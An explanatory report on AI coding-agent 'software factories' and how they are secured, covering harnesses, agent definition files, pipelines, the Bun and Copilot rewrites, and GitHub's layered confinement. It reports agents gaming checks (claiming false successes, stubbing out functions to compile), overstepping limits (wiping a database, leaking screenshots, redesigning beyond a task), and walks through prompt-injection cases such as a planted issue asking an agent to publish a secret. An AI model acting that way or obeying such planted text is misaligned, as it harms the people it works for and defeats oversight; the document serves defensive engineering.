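# Software Development Platforms Run by Orchestrated AI Agents, and How They Are Secured

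## What these platforms are and who might attack them

A software factory is a platform on which AI agents turn a request for software into code that is ready to merge or release. Someone describes a change in ordinary language, and several agents plan, write, test and review it. A person, an automatic check or both then determine whether the result is accepted. These platforms grew out of the coding assistants of the early 2020s, but they are harder to secure because an agent can open files, run commands and contact other computers, often with the same access as the developer who started it.

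One small request can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Suppose an employee at a web shop types "Add a password-reset page."

### One request and the parts that handle it

The language model at the centre of the system only produces text. It could write the code for a reset page, but it could not open the shop's files to see how logins work there, or put the new code in place. To do those things, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, files and limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening the login code, sees the result and chooses again, until it has finished the page or hits a limit.

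*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness so that a limit counts only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. A cap on the number of tool calls counts, but an instruction to be careful does not. A harness that re-runs the shop's tests before it accepts that the page is done also meets the requirement, and this is a sensible precaution because agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

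Harnesses vary widely in how much of this they include. The smallest that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python, and its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. It nonetheless scores in the same range on a standard bug-fixing benchmark as systems a thousand times its size, so good work from an agent is not evidence that it is well protected. OpenAI's Codex CLI is at the other end of the range, with policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and a sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and networks an agent can reach.

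The reset page also has to send email through a mail service outside the shop's code. An agent reaches outside systems like this through an MCP server, a program that offers it tools or data. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. One MCP server might let the agent send a test message, and another might let it read complaints from customers who have lost their passwords.

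If several agents share the job, something has to coordinate them. The orchestrator is the program or lead agent that divides the work, starts the other agents and passes results between them. (Usage varies. De Macedo keeps the word for software that runs fixed steps in a fixed order, whereas Barbaste and colleagues use it for any layer that directs harnesses from above.)

When the page is finished, the agents open a pull request, a proposed change to the shop's codebase that waits for checks before anyone merges it. Many of those checks run in CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated system that builds, tests and releases code whenever it changes. Agents can also run in CI/CD, as they do in Agentic Workflows, a product that the code-hosting company GitHub built on its own CI/CD service. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that, by default, everything in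 a job on that service shares one zone of trust, so any program in the job can read the access tokens that the others use. This suited scripts that did the same thing on every run, but it suits agents much less well because nobody can say beforehand what they will do.

### Completion, single agents and orchestration

A code-completion assistant leaves nearly all of the work to the developer. When GitHub released Copilot in 2021, the model suggested a continuation as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected it (Bhati, 2026, *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*). The assistant didn't run or change anything by itself. A single coding agent, such as Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, takes on the whole task. It reads the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. An orchestrated platform divides the task among several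 agents with separate jobs, while people set the goal and review or approve the work at a few points.

It is hard to say how common the orchestrated kind has become. In a March 2026 conference talk, *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani said that most developers had worked with a single assistant six months earlier and now managed a team of agents. Public code suggests more modest use. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) searched about 32,500 open-source projects and found signs of AI coding tools in 2,853 of them. Few of those defined any subagents, the specialised helpers that work alongside a main agent. But the sample excludes projects begun since the start of 2024 and all private company code, where one would expect to find most software factories, so it probably understates their use.

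Orchestrated agents differ from code completion, for security purposes, in how closely a person oversees each action. A developer using code completion sees each suggested line before accepting it, but nobody sees every command an agent runs unless the harness requires it. On an orchestrated platform, one agent's output also becomes the next agent's input, so a mistake or a planted instruction can pass through several agents before a person looks at anything. Bhati divides these systems into six layers, from the model up to governance, and judges governance (permissions, sandboxes, audit logs) to be the least mature.

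### Roles and limits as files

Many of these platforms are "software-defined", meaning that the agents' roles, tools, permissions and hand-offs sit in files next to the code, where people can review changes, keep every version and restore an earlier one. The basic unit is the agent definition, a version-controlled file that states an agent's instructions, model, tools, secrets and limits. GitHub (2025) introduced such files for its Copilot coding agent in October of that year, and GitHub's *Custom agents configuration* sets out the format. A short header describes the agent and lists its model, tools and any MCP servers. Up to 30,000 characters of prose instructions follow the header. The header can refer to a secret by name, while the secret itself stays in the settings of the repository, which holds the project's code and history.

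Two of GitHub's own examples show which limits such a file enforces. The planning agent's file lists only tools for reading, searching and editing files, so the agent has no tool for running commands. The testing agent's file has no tool list, which under GitHub's rules enables every tool. The file's only safeguard for production code is an instruction to avoid changing it unless someone asks.

Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory*, an account of building an agent team called Squad on top of Copilot, treats the difference between a request and a boundary as basic. An agent can ignore an instruction not to write outside a certain folder, but a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a set moment such as just before a tool call, can block the write. More than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a shared format for instruction files. *Instruction Adherence in Coding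 Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that such a file also has no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. Builders seem to have noticed these weaknesses. When Barbaste and colleagues compared the same eight harnesses one quarter apart, they found rules of behaviour moving from prompts into configuration.

The files can also define hand-offs between agents. In a guide from GitHub's collection of community examples, a planning agent passes its plan to a coding agent, which passes its code to a reviewer. A person presses a button at each step. These hand-offs work in the VS Code editor, but the coding agent on GitHub's website ignores them. Squad keeps rules for assigning work to agents in one file and past decisions in another, which every agent reads before it starts.

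A team can therefore debug its agents much as it debugs its code. If the shop's testing agent began to approve reset pages that accept expired links, the company could check when someone last changed the agent's file and restore the earlier version. GitHub ties each version of an agent to a particular saved state of that file, and later work on a pull request uses the same version that opened it.

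However, the files also become worth attacking, and they can leak. If two agent definitions share a name, GitHub uses the repository's version instead of the organisation's, so anyone who can edit the repository can replace a company-wide agent with a less restrictive one. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes a leak that happened without an attacker. Claude Code lets developers save their approval of a command so that they aren't asked again. The security company Apiiro found that these saved approvals had exposed 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords, across 1,994 repositories.

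### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. For example, the agent that builds the reset page might read customers' complaints for background, and one of them might contain a line asking the agent for a copy of the customer list.

The agent may comply because the model receives the company's instructions, the shop's code and the complaint in the same stream of text, and only predicts what text comes next. Nothing in the stream marks one passage as an order and another as information.

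Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that the comparison is dangerous. Databases treat commands and data differently, so programmers could fix the underlying flaw by ensuring that the database never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no such built-in distinction, so developers can only reduce the odds of a successful attack by labeling untrusted text, training the model to give priority to its instructions, or trying to detect attacks.

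David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. At worst, an injection can then do whatever the attacker could do with the agent's tools. David C also sees "a good chance" that injection will never be fully cured. Even without certainty about that, a company that cannot tolerate the risk left after its safeguards may have picked the wrong job for a language model.

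### Four sources of harm

An outsider without an account on the company's systems can attack by planting text in a web page or bug report that an agent reads. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, that could lead agents to sensitive data through the developer's permissions. The first risk is to secrets, since a misled agent can collect and publish passwords and access tokens. The second is to the codebase. GitHub's engineers note that even an agent with no access to secrets can overwhelm a project's maintainers with pointless pull requests.

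A supplier can do harm without manipulating the model. The reset page will probably rely on someone else's package for sending mail and on someone else's MCP server, and if an attacker controls either one, the hostile code runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* treats MCP servers as untrusted and assumes that an attacker may take over a component and make it do anything its privileges allow. Instruction files can carry the same danger, according to research cited in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point*, reports real attacks on the systems around the agents, in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to take secrets, compromise automated workflows and target software supply chains. Such attacks endanger the software's users as well as the platform, because a tainted package ships inside the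 finished product.

A customer can also be the attacker. They might order a page that imitates a bank's and keeps whatever visitors type into it. This order looks much like the shop's honest request and comes from the person the agents are supposed to obey, so a defence against planted text would find nothing. The people at risk are those who will use the finished software, and they have no say in how the platform works. There is little evidence about malicious customers. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a related case, in which someone with little skill used AI agents to attack other people's systems. The case shows that such users exist, but not whether a software factory would fill their orders.

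Finally, an agent can overstep with no attacker present, and many such cases have been reported. In September 2026 Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents had posted internal images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the agents had relied on public workarounds for sharing screenshots. In April an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). Squad's developers describe a milder form, in which an agent with a written role and a narrow task may still treat "fix this test" as a reason to redesign the login system. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage without an attacker,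 though Cyera sells protection against such damage and so has reason to count generously. Production systems and any confidential data the agent handles are the most exposed.

People who secure these platforms take three main positions on where to focus their effort. Some would limit in advance which files, secrets and networks the agent can reach, so that even a thoroughly misled agent can do little damage. Others would have a person or a second model allow or block each action before it takes effect. A third group would judge the finished software, arguing that users receive the code, not the agent, and that sufficiently rigorous tests will stop bad code whatever produced it.

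## How orchestrated agents turn a request into merged code

A software factory handles a request in stages, and each stage produces something the next one uses, such as a ticket, a plan or a tested change. Platforms differ in how many stages they have and how much they leave to the model. The table shows the web shop's password-reset page going through a fairly typical sequence of stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What decides the next step |
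|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | "Add a password-reset page" | A ticket in a queue | Fixed code, which starts a run when a ticket has the right label |
| Specification | The ticket | Requirements that a test can check, such as "a link expires after one hour" | A model, which can also put questions to a person |
| Planning | The requirements and the existing code | A list of tasks, files to change and tests to pass | Usually a person, who approves the plan |
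| Coding | One task and a separate copy of the codebase | A proposed change | A model, until it finishes or hits a limit |
| Testing | The proposed change | A pass, or a list of failures | Fixed code, which sends failures back to the coding agent |
| Review | The change and the project's rules | Approval or comments | A second model, a person or both |
| Merge | The approved change | A new version of the shop's codebase | Fixed code, if every required check has passed |
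| Monitoring | Errors from the live site | New tickets | A model, which judges what is worth reporting |

The last column matters most for security. If fixed code controls a step, an agent that has made a mistake or followed a planted instruction can't use persuasion to get past it. In *The Pipeline*, a chapter on building software factories, fixed code controls every boundary between stages. The stages form a state machine, a program that permits only certain moves, and an agent's work goes forward only when it meets set criteria.

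Other builders leave more decisions to the agent. Nx, which makes build tools, published a task prompt with instructions for the coding agent to check whether its finished change is trivial and to call for a critical review only if it isn't. This saves time on small fixes, but it also lets the agent that wrote the code decide whether that code gets a review.

### From ticket to approved plan

Work usually arrives through tools the company already has. Osmani describes factories that pick up jobs from Slack messages, GitHub issues or a backlog and run them in an isolated cloud environment. In Osmani's experience, one reason to build a factory is to stop two sessions from claiming the same issue.

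Companies tend to reach this point gradually. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes one firm, Imprint, where every engineer was using Claude Code in January. By June the firm had replaced its ticketing system because its poor visibility and complicated permissions were holding the agents back. The new system showed how many tickets were trivial. Handling them from developers' own machines didn't scale, so in July the firm introduced an orchestrated system called Agent Fleet.

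Once a ticket is in the queue, agents turn it into documents. A guide from freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, describes a version of this process that it credits to Anthropic. In the planning stage, agents write down the problem in the requester's own words. In the design stage, they add requirements and constraints, and flag any open concerns next to the relevant text. The build stage then starts with a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the changes and the tests that will confirm them. All of these documents are kept under version control with the code.

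The documents are necessary because agents don't share a memory. The agent that writes the reset page knows what the specifying agent learned about the shop's login system only if that agent wrote it down. Written plans also give a person something short to check before any code exists, when a misunderstanding is easiest to fix. *AI Agent Development Workflow from Brief to Pull Request* (Conroy-Jones, 2026) describes a process in which a separate agent reviews the plan, and a person is needed only at that point. A large piece of work that used to take three weeks now takes an afternoon, and it arrives as forty small work items instead of six tickets.

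Nx doubts that good documents are enough. Engineers have often tried to do the hard thinking in a design written beforehand, and Nx argues that this has never worked because nobody can plan something complex separately from building it. That seems right for a change with many unknowns. For example, the agent coding the reset page may discover that the shop stores customers' email addresses in two places, which the plan didn't mention. A pipeline therefore needs a way to return from coding to planning, or the agent will have to improvise.

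### Coding in separate copies

Each coding agent normally works in its own copy of the codebase, so that one agent's half-finished edits don't break another's tests. Git, the standard version-control tool, keeps the overhead fairly low with worktrees, which are separate working folders that share one project history. Imprint went further and set up about ten workspaces, each with its own copy of every repository, so that one agent could prepare matching changes to the website, the servers behind it and the data systems.

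The harness starts each agent from its agent definition. An invented one for the reset page might look like this (products use different field names):

```yaml
name: account-coder
description: Carries out one approved task in the accounts code
model: example-model-2
tools: [read, search, edit, run_tests]
secrets: [MAIL_TEST_KEY]
limits:
  max_steps: 80
  writable: src/accounts/
instructions: |
  Do only the task you are given from plan.md.
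  Never change an existing test to make it pass.
```

The `name` lets the orchestrator start this agent and lets people find its actions in the logs. The `description` helps the orchestrator pick an agent for a task. The `model` line fixes which language model runs, so an upgrade doesn't change the agent's behaviour unnoticed.

The `tools` line lets the agent read, search and edit files and run the shop's tests, but gives it no tool for browsing the web or running arbitrary commands. However, `run_tests` still lets the agent execute code it has just written, because the tests run that code. The `secrets` line gives only the name of a key for the mail service, as in GitHub's format. A test key should do less harm than the real one if it leaks.

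Under `limits`, `max_steps` ends the run after eighty actions, and `writable` restricts edits to one folder. If the harness checks only the edit tool, code that runs during a test could still write elsewhere, so a careful builder would also enforce the folder limit in the sandbox.

The two `instructions` are requests to the model. The folder restriction may also enforce the one about tests, since an agent confined to `src/accounts/` can't alter tests that the shop keeps in another folder. No similar restriction stops the agent from doing more than its task within `src/accounts/`.

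### From tests to the live site

Tests give the coding agent quick and fairly objective feedback. CircleCI (2026), which sells CI/CD services, describes a tool that tests an agent's unfinished work before anyone opens a pull request. The tool copies the work to a separate machine and runs the tests there. If a test fails, the error text goes back into the agent's context, the agent edits the code, and the tool copies the new version across and tries again. Fixed code determines the test results, and the model chooses how to respond to failures.

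Code review checks what the tests don't, such as whether the code follows the team's conventions. An agent needs those conventions written down, and a CircleCI tutorial shows how to extract them from a project's old review comments. The resulting rules apply both on the developer's machine and in CI/CD.

The main danger at the merge stage is that the code changes after someone has approved it. A workflow from ChatPRD deals with this by tying each approval to one commit, a saved state of the code with its own identifier. A person sees a preview in Slack and approves it with a rocket emoji. Before merging, the agent must confirm that the commit is still the newest and that its checks still pass. If either condition fails, the agent must ask for approval again.

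Some factories also generate their own requests. Osmani describes a monitoring agent that watches the live product and files new issues, which enter the queue like any other request. According to the abstract for QCon AI's *A Software Factory Build Report* (2026), the software company Tessl has a factory that merges more than 1,000 pull requests a week. Its maintenance agents raise issues about the factory itself, and some of the resulting changes merge without the staff ever knowing about them.

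*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani, 2026) calls a factory "light" if people stay in the loop and "dark" if agents scope, build and ship code that hardly anyone reads. StrongDM's factory, which has no human code review, is dark. Osmani worries that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it.

### CircleCI's factory

CircleCI assembled these stages one at a time in its own factory. According to *How we built a software factory that builds itself* (Webster, 2026), the company had no overall plan at the start. Its engineers were already using coding agents, and pull requests were piling up faster than people could review them. The company started with a reviewing agent, which compares each change with the repository's rules and posts either an approval or comments on GitHub.

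The reviewing agent sped up reviews, but engineers still had to answer comments, rerun tests, resolve conflicts and send each change back for another review. CircleCI already had isolated environments for agents, a tool for running a project's checks in them, and a service that selects the tests relevant to a change. It lacked a common process to connect these, so each engineer would have had to build one.

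Chunk factory turns a request into a plan, which an engineer approves. The factory then coordinates agents through coding, testing and review. If a test fails or a reviewer asks for changes, it sends the feedback to the agents, and the cycle repeats until the pull request passes its checks and is ready to merge.

CircleCI reports that its reviewing agent handled 18 pull requests a week in June 2026 and 724 in November. In the three repositories where CircleCI develops the factory, weekly merges rose from 21 to 164, and the factory opened 130 of the 164. In one of the three, the median time to merge a change fell from 23.1 hours in August to 0.9 hours in November.

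These numbers measure speed and are weak evidence of code quality. The reviewing agent has approved nearly 3,900 of the more than 5,000 pull requests it has seen, or a little under four in five, which could reflect good code or a lenient reviewer. The gains in merging also come from the factory's own repositories, where the engineers know both the code and the tool unusually well. In addition, CircleCI sells several of the factory's parts.

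CircleCI's customers generally haven't had the same experience. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a CircleCI newsletter, draws on more than 22 million CI/CD runs from August 2026. On a typical day, 40 percent more runs were active on unmerged work than at the start of the year. Builds had become more reliable and broken ones were fixed sooner, but most teams weren't shipping any faster. Agents had made it easy to start work, while reviewing and combining the results still required human attention.

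### Three ways to organise the agents

The oldest approach gives agents the job titles of a human software company. The best-known examples are MetaGPT and ChatDev, two research systems from 2023. Bhati describes MetaGPT as having product manager, architect, engineer and tester agents that follow standard operating procedures, while ChatDev's agents pass work along through a chain of chats. The sequence is fixed, so it is easy to follow and audit. A later system, AgileCoder, added sprints, the short repeated cycles in which many human teams work.

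In a planner-and-workers design, a lead agent splits up the job and assigns the parts to other agents. A second freeCodeCamp guide builds one with seven helpers, including a researcher, a specification writer, separate builders for a website's front end and back end, and a test verifier. The lead agent can also create helpers as it works. At an OpenAI-hosted event, the engineer Friel asked Codex to rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that works out which parts of a project need rebuilding, in another programming language. Codex started its own sub-agents, kept a long-running plan and created a "watchdog" agent to keep the work in line with the requirements. This flexibility suits jobs whose parts can't be listed in advance, but a poor decision by the lead agent affects every worker.

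In the third design, an ordinary program coordinates the work and starts a short-lived agent for each small task. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code depends on it. Sumner, who created Bun, used about 50 scripted loops to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In a typical loop, one agent did a task from a list, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The agents did not choose this order, although Claude wrote the loops and changed them when Sumner asked.

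All three designs have to work within a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Role-based systems pass a summary or document from one stage to the next. A lead agent can send a worker to read a large part of the codebase and get back only the findings, though on a long job these reports still fill up the lead agent's own context. Sumner's program gave each agent one small piece of work and two shared reference files. One described how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and the other recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. An error in either file could have spread to all 1,448 source files, so Sumner read both references personally, had agents look for flaws in them, and tried the process on three source files first.

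Agents that work in sequence rarely make conflicting edits, because only one of them changes the code at a time. When agents work in parallel, a lead agent can try to give them tasks that don't overlap. Giving each agent a separate copy of the code also helps, but if two agents both edit the shop's login code, their edits will still conflict when they are merged. The problem gets much worse with large numbers of agents. About two minutes into Sumner's first full run, one agent set aside all uncommitted work in the folder, another brought some back, and a third threw away whatever wasn't saved.

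Bun's repository was so large that giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four copies and assigned 16 agents to each. Sumner told the agents never to use any Git command except to save a specific file, which was apparently enough for that job. When the agents began running Bun's heaviest tests, some of which start thousands of processes, Sumner decided that they needed stronger isolation than instructions could provide and had the operating system cap their memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

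Errors can also build up from stage to stage. If each of eight stages gets its part right 95 percent of the time and nothing checks the work, all eight will be right in only about 66 percent of runs (0.95 to the power of 8). If a check after each stage catches and repairs four errors in five, the figure rises to about 92 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic if the checker is the same model as the author and tends to miss the same errors.

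In role-based systems, a tester looks for errors near the end, when a misread requirement may already have shaped everything. Friel's watchdog checked for drift throughout. Sumner put reviewers inside every loop and showed them only the change, without the author's reasoning, on the theory that an agent, like a person, is biased towards getting its own code accepted. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection later but freed the memory immediately, so the library would have kept using the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

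Sumner also changed the process instead of correcting code by hand. When told to make everything compile, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones and began writing long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

### What these systems have built

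The Bun rewrite took 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 agents worked at a time on 535,496 lines of Zig, and the final change added about a million lines. The rewrite would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had early access to the Claude Fable 5 model, so few other teams could have done the same at the time.

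This was clearly an orchestrated team, but Sumner supervised it, spending most of those days watching the loops, reading their output and having Claude repair them. Sumner also read a lot of the new code next to the old, and checked that the tests were really running before merging.

Those tests were a large part of why the project worked. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. Every test passed before the merge, and nobody deleted or skipped any. Still, 19 known faults got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always ran the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust left that code out of release builds, so a feature worked in development builds and broke for users.

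*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) explains that rewrites suit agents well because the old program serves as a specification that anyone can compare the new one with. Agents miss the old program's hidden behaviour, as Bun's 19 faults illustrate. New products are harder because nobody has yet decided what correct behaviour would be. The shop's reset page falls somewhere in between, with a few rules that are easy to test and many choices that require judgement.

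The engineer Stephen Toub moved the software behind GitHub Copilot from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The work took roughly $120,000 in model use and three weeks of Toub's time. The team replaced one component per pull request and shipped 135 releases during the migration, which avoided a risky switch at the end. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) thinks a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

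GitHub advertised the migration of Copilot's runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, finds this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. The project looks more like one engineer steering agents with colleagues' help than a fully automated process. Its 128 pull requests averaged over 6,000 lines each, too many to read closely, and Jovanović notes that no human read all the Rust. The migrated software is Copilot's harness, so agents have now written most of the code that runs other agents' tools and sessions.

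In *From Translation to Superset*, Wang and Sengupta (2026) of JP Morgan also translated a harness, but with a language model in a loop instead of a large team of agents. The model turned Codex CLI's 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and scores on public benchmarks guided each round of improvement. Relying on these scores makes the process easy to automate, but it gives the model no feedback on behaviour that the benchmarks don't measure, including most security limits.

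OpenAI has used agents to build products from scratch. A summary of its February 2026 account, *Harness Engineering: Leveraging Codex in an Agent-First World*, describes a team of three engineers, later seven, who produced about a million lines of code in five months, none of it written by hand. They averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day and estimated that the work took a tenth of the usual time. The engineers directed many agent runs by designing the agents' environment, stating what they wanted and building the feedback loops.

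A later OpenAI team built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks, again with no human-written code. According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), the team's Brian Yang credited layers of tests, sandboxes and batched reviews of pull requests. Yang also reported that agents wrote sloppy code and took unsafe actions, and he advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant for office work, shows how quickly a small team can merge code. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026), an account by one of its engineers, reports that the team took it from an empty repository to worldwide release in about four and a half months. On 21 October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into its main codebase. That is about 135 per engineer, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day.

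Because no one could review code properly at that speed, automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change. The engineers concentrated on risky changes, effects on the live service and cases where the reviewers disagreed. They also set the security boundaries, so the agents could propose any change but could not decide what the system would allow.

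## The case for confining the agent

People who favour confinement assume that someone will eventually mislead the agent, and they rely on software outside the model to limit the damage. If the agent building the shop's password-reset page cannot reach the customer database, a planted request for the customer list will fail no matter how persuasive it is.

The main reason not to rely on detecting planted instructions is that attackers can try as often as they like. If a filter catches 99 out of 100 and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^100). If a network connection is closed, however, rewording an instruction won't open it. The attacker would need a flaw in the software that keeps it closed, and engineers can find and fix such flaws as they do other bugs.

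Confinement also works the same way whatever has gone wrong. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs that treats the agent itself as the adversary, whether it has read a planted instruction or its model has made something up. A malicious package that the agent installs would face the same limits.

The principle is much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long included least privilege, giving each user or program only the access its job requires, in its catalogue of security controls. The catalogue also includes blocking all network connections except those specifically allowed. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate guidance for single agents and for groups of them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "excessive agency" in its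 2025 list for language-model applications. It advises developers to give a model fewer tools and narrower permissions, and to have the systems it contacts check each request. OWASP also recommends human approval for high-impact actions, so it doesn't treat confinement as sufficient.

### How GitHub confines its agents

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub's CI/CD service to do jobs such as sorting new issues, writing tests and updating documentation. GitHub made it generally available on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

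GitHub assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate through unintended channels and misuse the channels it has. Each component runs in a container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes. The design must stay secure even if an attacker takes complete control of the agent's container. GitHub does trust the hardware, the kernel (the core of the operating system) and three privileged containers of its own. The design doesn't cover side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing.

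The protections form three layers. The bottom layer, the substrate, is a virtual machine and the containers on it, which keep the components apart. The configuration layer determines which components exist, which can communicate and which access tokens each receives. The planning layer divides a run into stages and sets what can pass from one to the next.

Each layer limits the damage when something goes wrong above it. For example, if a careless plan lets the agent propose too many kinds of change, the substrate still stops it from reading another container's memory. But GitHub acknowledges that if the substrate fails, the protections above it may fail as well.

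A workflow begins as a text file with a short header and instructions in ordinary English. The web shop could answer new issues with the one below, adapted from a sample in GitHub's slides:

```yaml
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
---
Read the new issue. Say which part of the shop's
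code it concerns, and ask for any missing details.
```

The `on` lines start a run whenever someone opens an issue. The `permissions` lines let the agent read the code and the issues but not change them. The `network` lines restrict the agent to a basic set of addresses, and `safe-outputs` lets it propose a single comment.

A compiler, which is an ordinary program rather than a model, turns this file into a fixed set of jobs for the CI/CD service. In the default strict mode, it rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permissions or uses a wildcard in place of specific network addresses. It also ties each outside component to an exact version so that a supplier can't quietly substitute another. The compiler therefore sets what the agent can do before the agent reads a stranger's issue. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) adds a defence against later edits to the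 settings. The compiler records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the header, and the system checks it again before the workflow runs.

### Keys, networks and files

GitHub wanted its agents to have no access to secrets, but an agent needs a key to use its own model. GitHub therefore keeps the key in an API proxy, which runs in a separate container. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the model provider.

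However, GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container, so a malicious package there could presumably make its own model requests. Rojas reports a default spending cap of $10 per run, which would at least keep the bill small.

A second trusted container, the MCP gateway, does a similar job for outside tools. It starts each MCP server in its own container and keeps the servers' credentials away from the agent. It also limits the agent to a list of permitted tools. For the shop's agent, that list might include tools for reading issues and searching code, but not the tool for deleting a repository.

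The firewall provides egress control. All of the agent's web traffic must pass through it, and it forwards only requests to addresses on the workflow's list. The list for an agent that writes Python code might include the site that distributes Python packages. If someone persuades the agent to send data to an unlisted server, the firewall drops the request and records the attempt.

Files proved harder to restrict. Coding agents need compilers, scripts and other programs from the machine they run on, and many break in a container without them. GitHub describes a compromise that gives the agent read-only access to the machine's file system and hides selected parts behind empty folders. The agent keeps its tools, but GitHub has to work out in advance what to hide.

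### Staged writes

An agent that holds no secrets can still do harm by changing things. GitHub therefore stages every write, so the agent can only propose changes. The agent records its proposals in a file while it runs. After it finishes, a separate job with write permission checks each proposal and applies those that pass.

The checks are fixed code and cover the kind, number and content of the proposals. A workflow's author might allow only comments and pull requests, with at most three pull requests per run. The code then removes unapproved links and anything that looks like a password or token. GitHub also limits where a change can go. Unless the author says otherwise, a comment can only appear on the issue that started the run, so a misled agent can't pick a different target.

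The job that applies the changes gets only the permissions it needs, so one that posts comments, for instance, can't alter code. Authors can also require a person's approval before any write job runs, and GitHub has a second model scan the proposals for threats.

GitHub considered and rejected three simpler arrangements. If agents could make no changes, they could only give advice, and if a person had to approve everything, that would create a bottleneck. Giving agents broad access would avoid both problems, but GitHub found the risk unacceptable.

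Staged writes don't by themselves protect an agent's memory. Workflows can save notes for later runs, so a run that reads a stranger's issue might record something false that a more trusted run later relies on. GitHub assigns each run one of four trust levels, from "merged" down to "none", and keeps separate notes for each level that only runs at that level can write to. When GitHub (2026) opened the product to the public in June, it also applied an integrity filter to the GitHub content that agents read.

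### A planted issue that asks for a secret

Suppose the shop keeps its code private but takes bug reports in a public repository. It lets the workflow above read both so that it can get useful answers. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a complaint about the reset page but also contains an instruction for the agent to publish the key for the shop's mail service.

Before the agent reads the issue, deterministic code removes hidden control characters and untrusted links, shortens very long text and disables mentions that would notify other users. It can't remove an instruction written in plain English. The case for confinement therefore assumes that the agent obeys such an instruction and looks for the key.

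The configuration layer may already have defeated the attack. This workflow has no mail server, so no job in the run needs the mail key. The token that can post comments belongs to a job that hasn't started yet. If the shop added an MCP server for mail, the gateway would hold the key, and the substrate would stop the agent from reading the gateway's memory or files.

However, a developer may have saved the mail key in the private code by mistake. The agent can read that code because the shop wanted it to, and no layer can distinguish a helpful reading of a file from a harmful one. The firewall would still stop the agent from sending the key to the attacker's server, but the agent could send it to any site on the list of allowed addresses that accepts uploads.

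The agent's remaining option is to put the key in its comment. The planning layer allows one comment, on this issue only, so the agent can't flood the repository or edit the code. If the key has a recognisable format, the filter removes it. An ordinary-looking password or a description of the shop's unreleased products might get through, and then the scanning model or a human reviewer would have to catch it.

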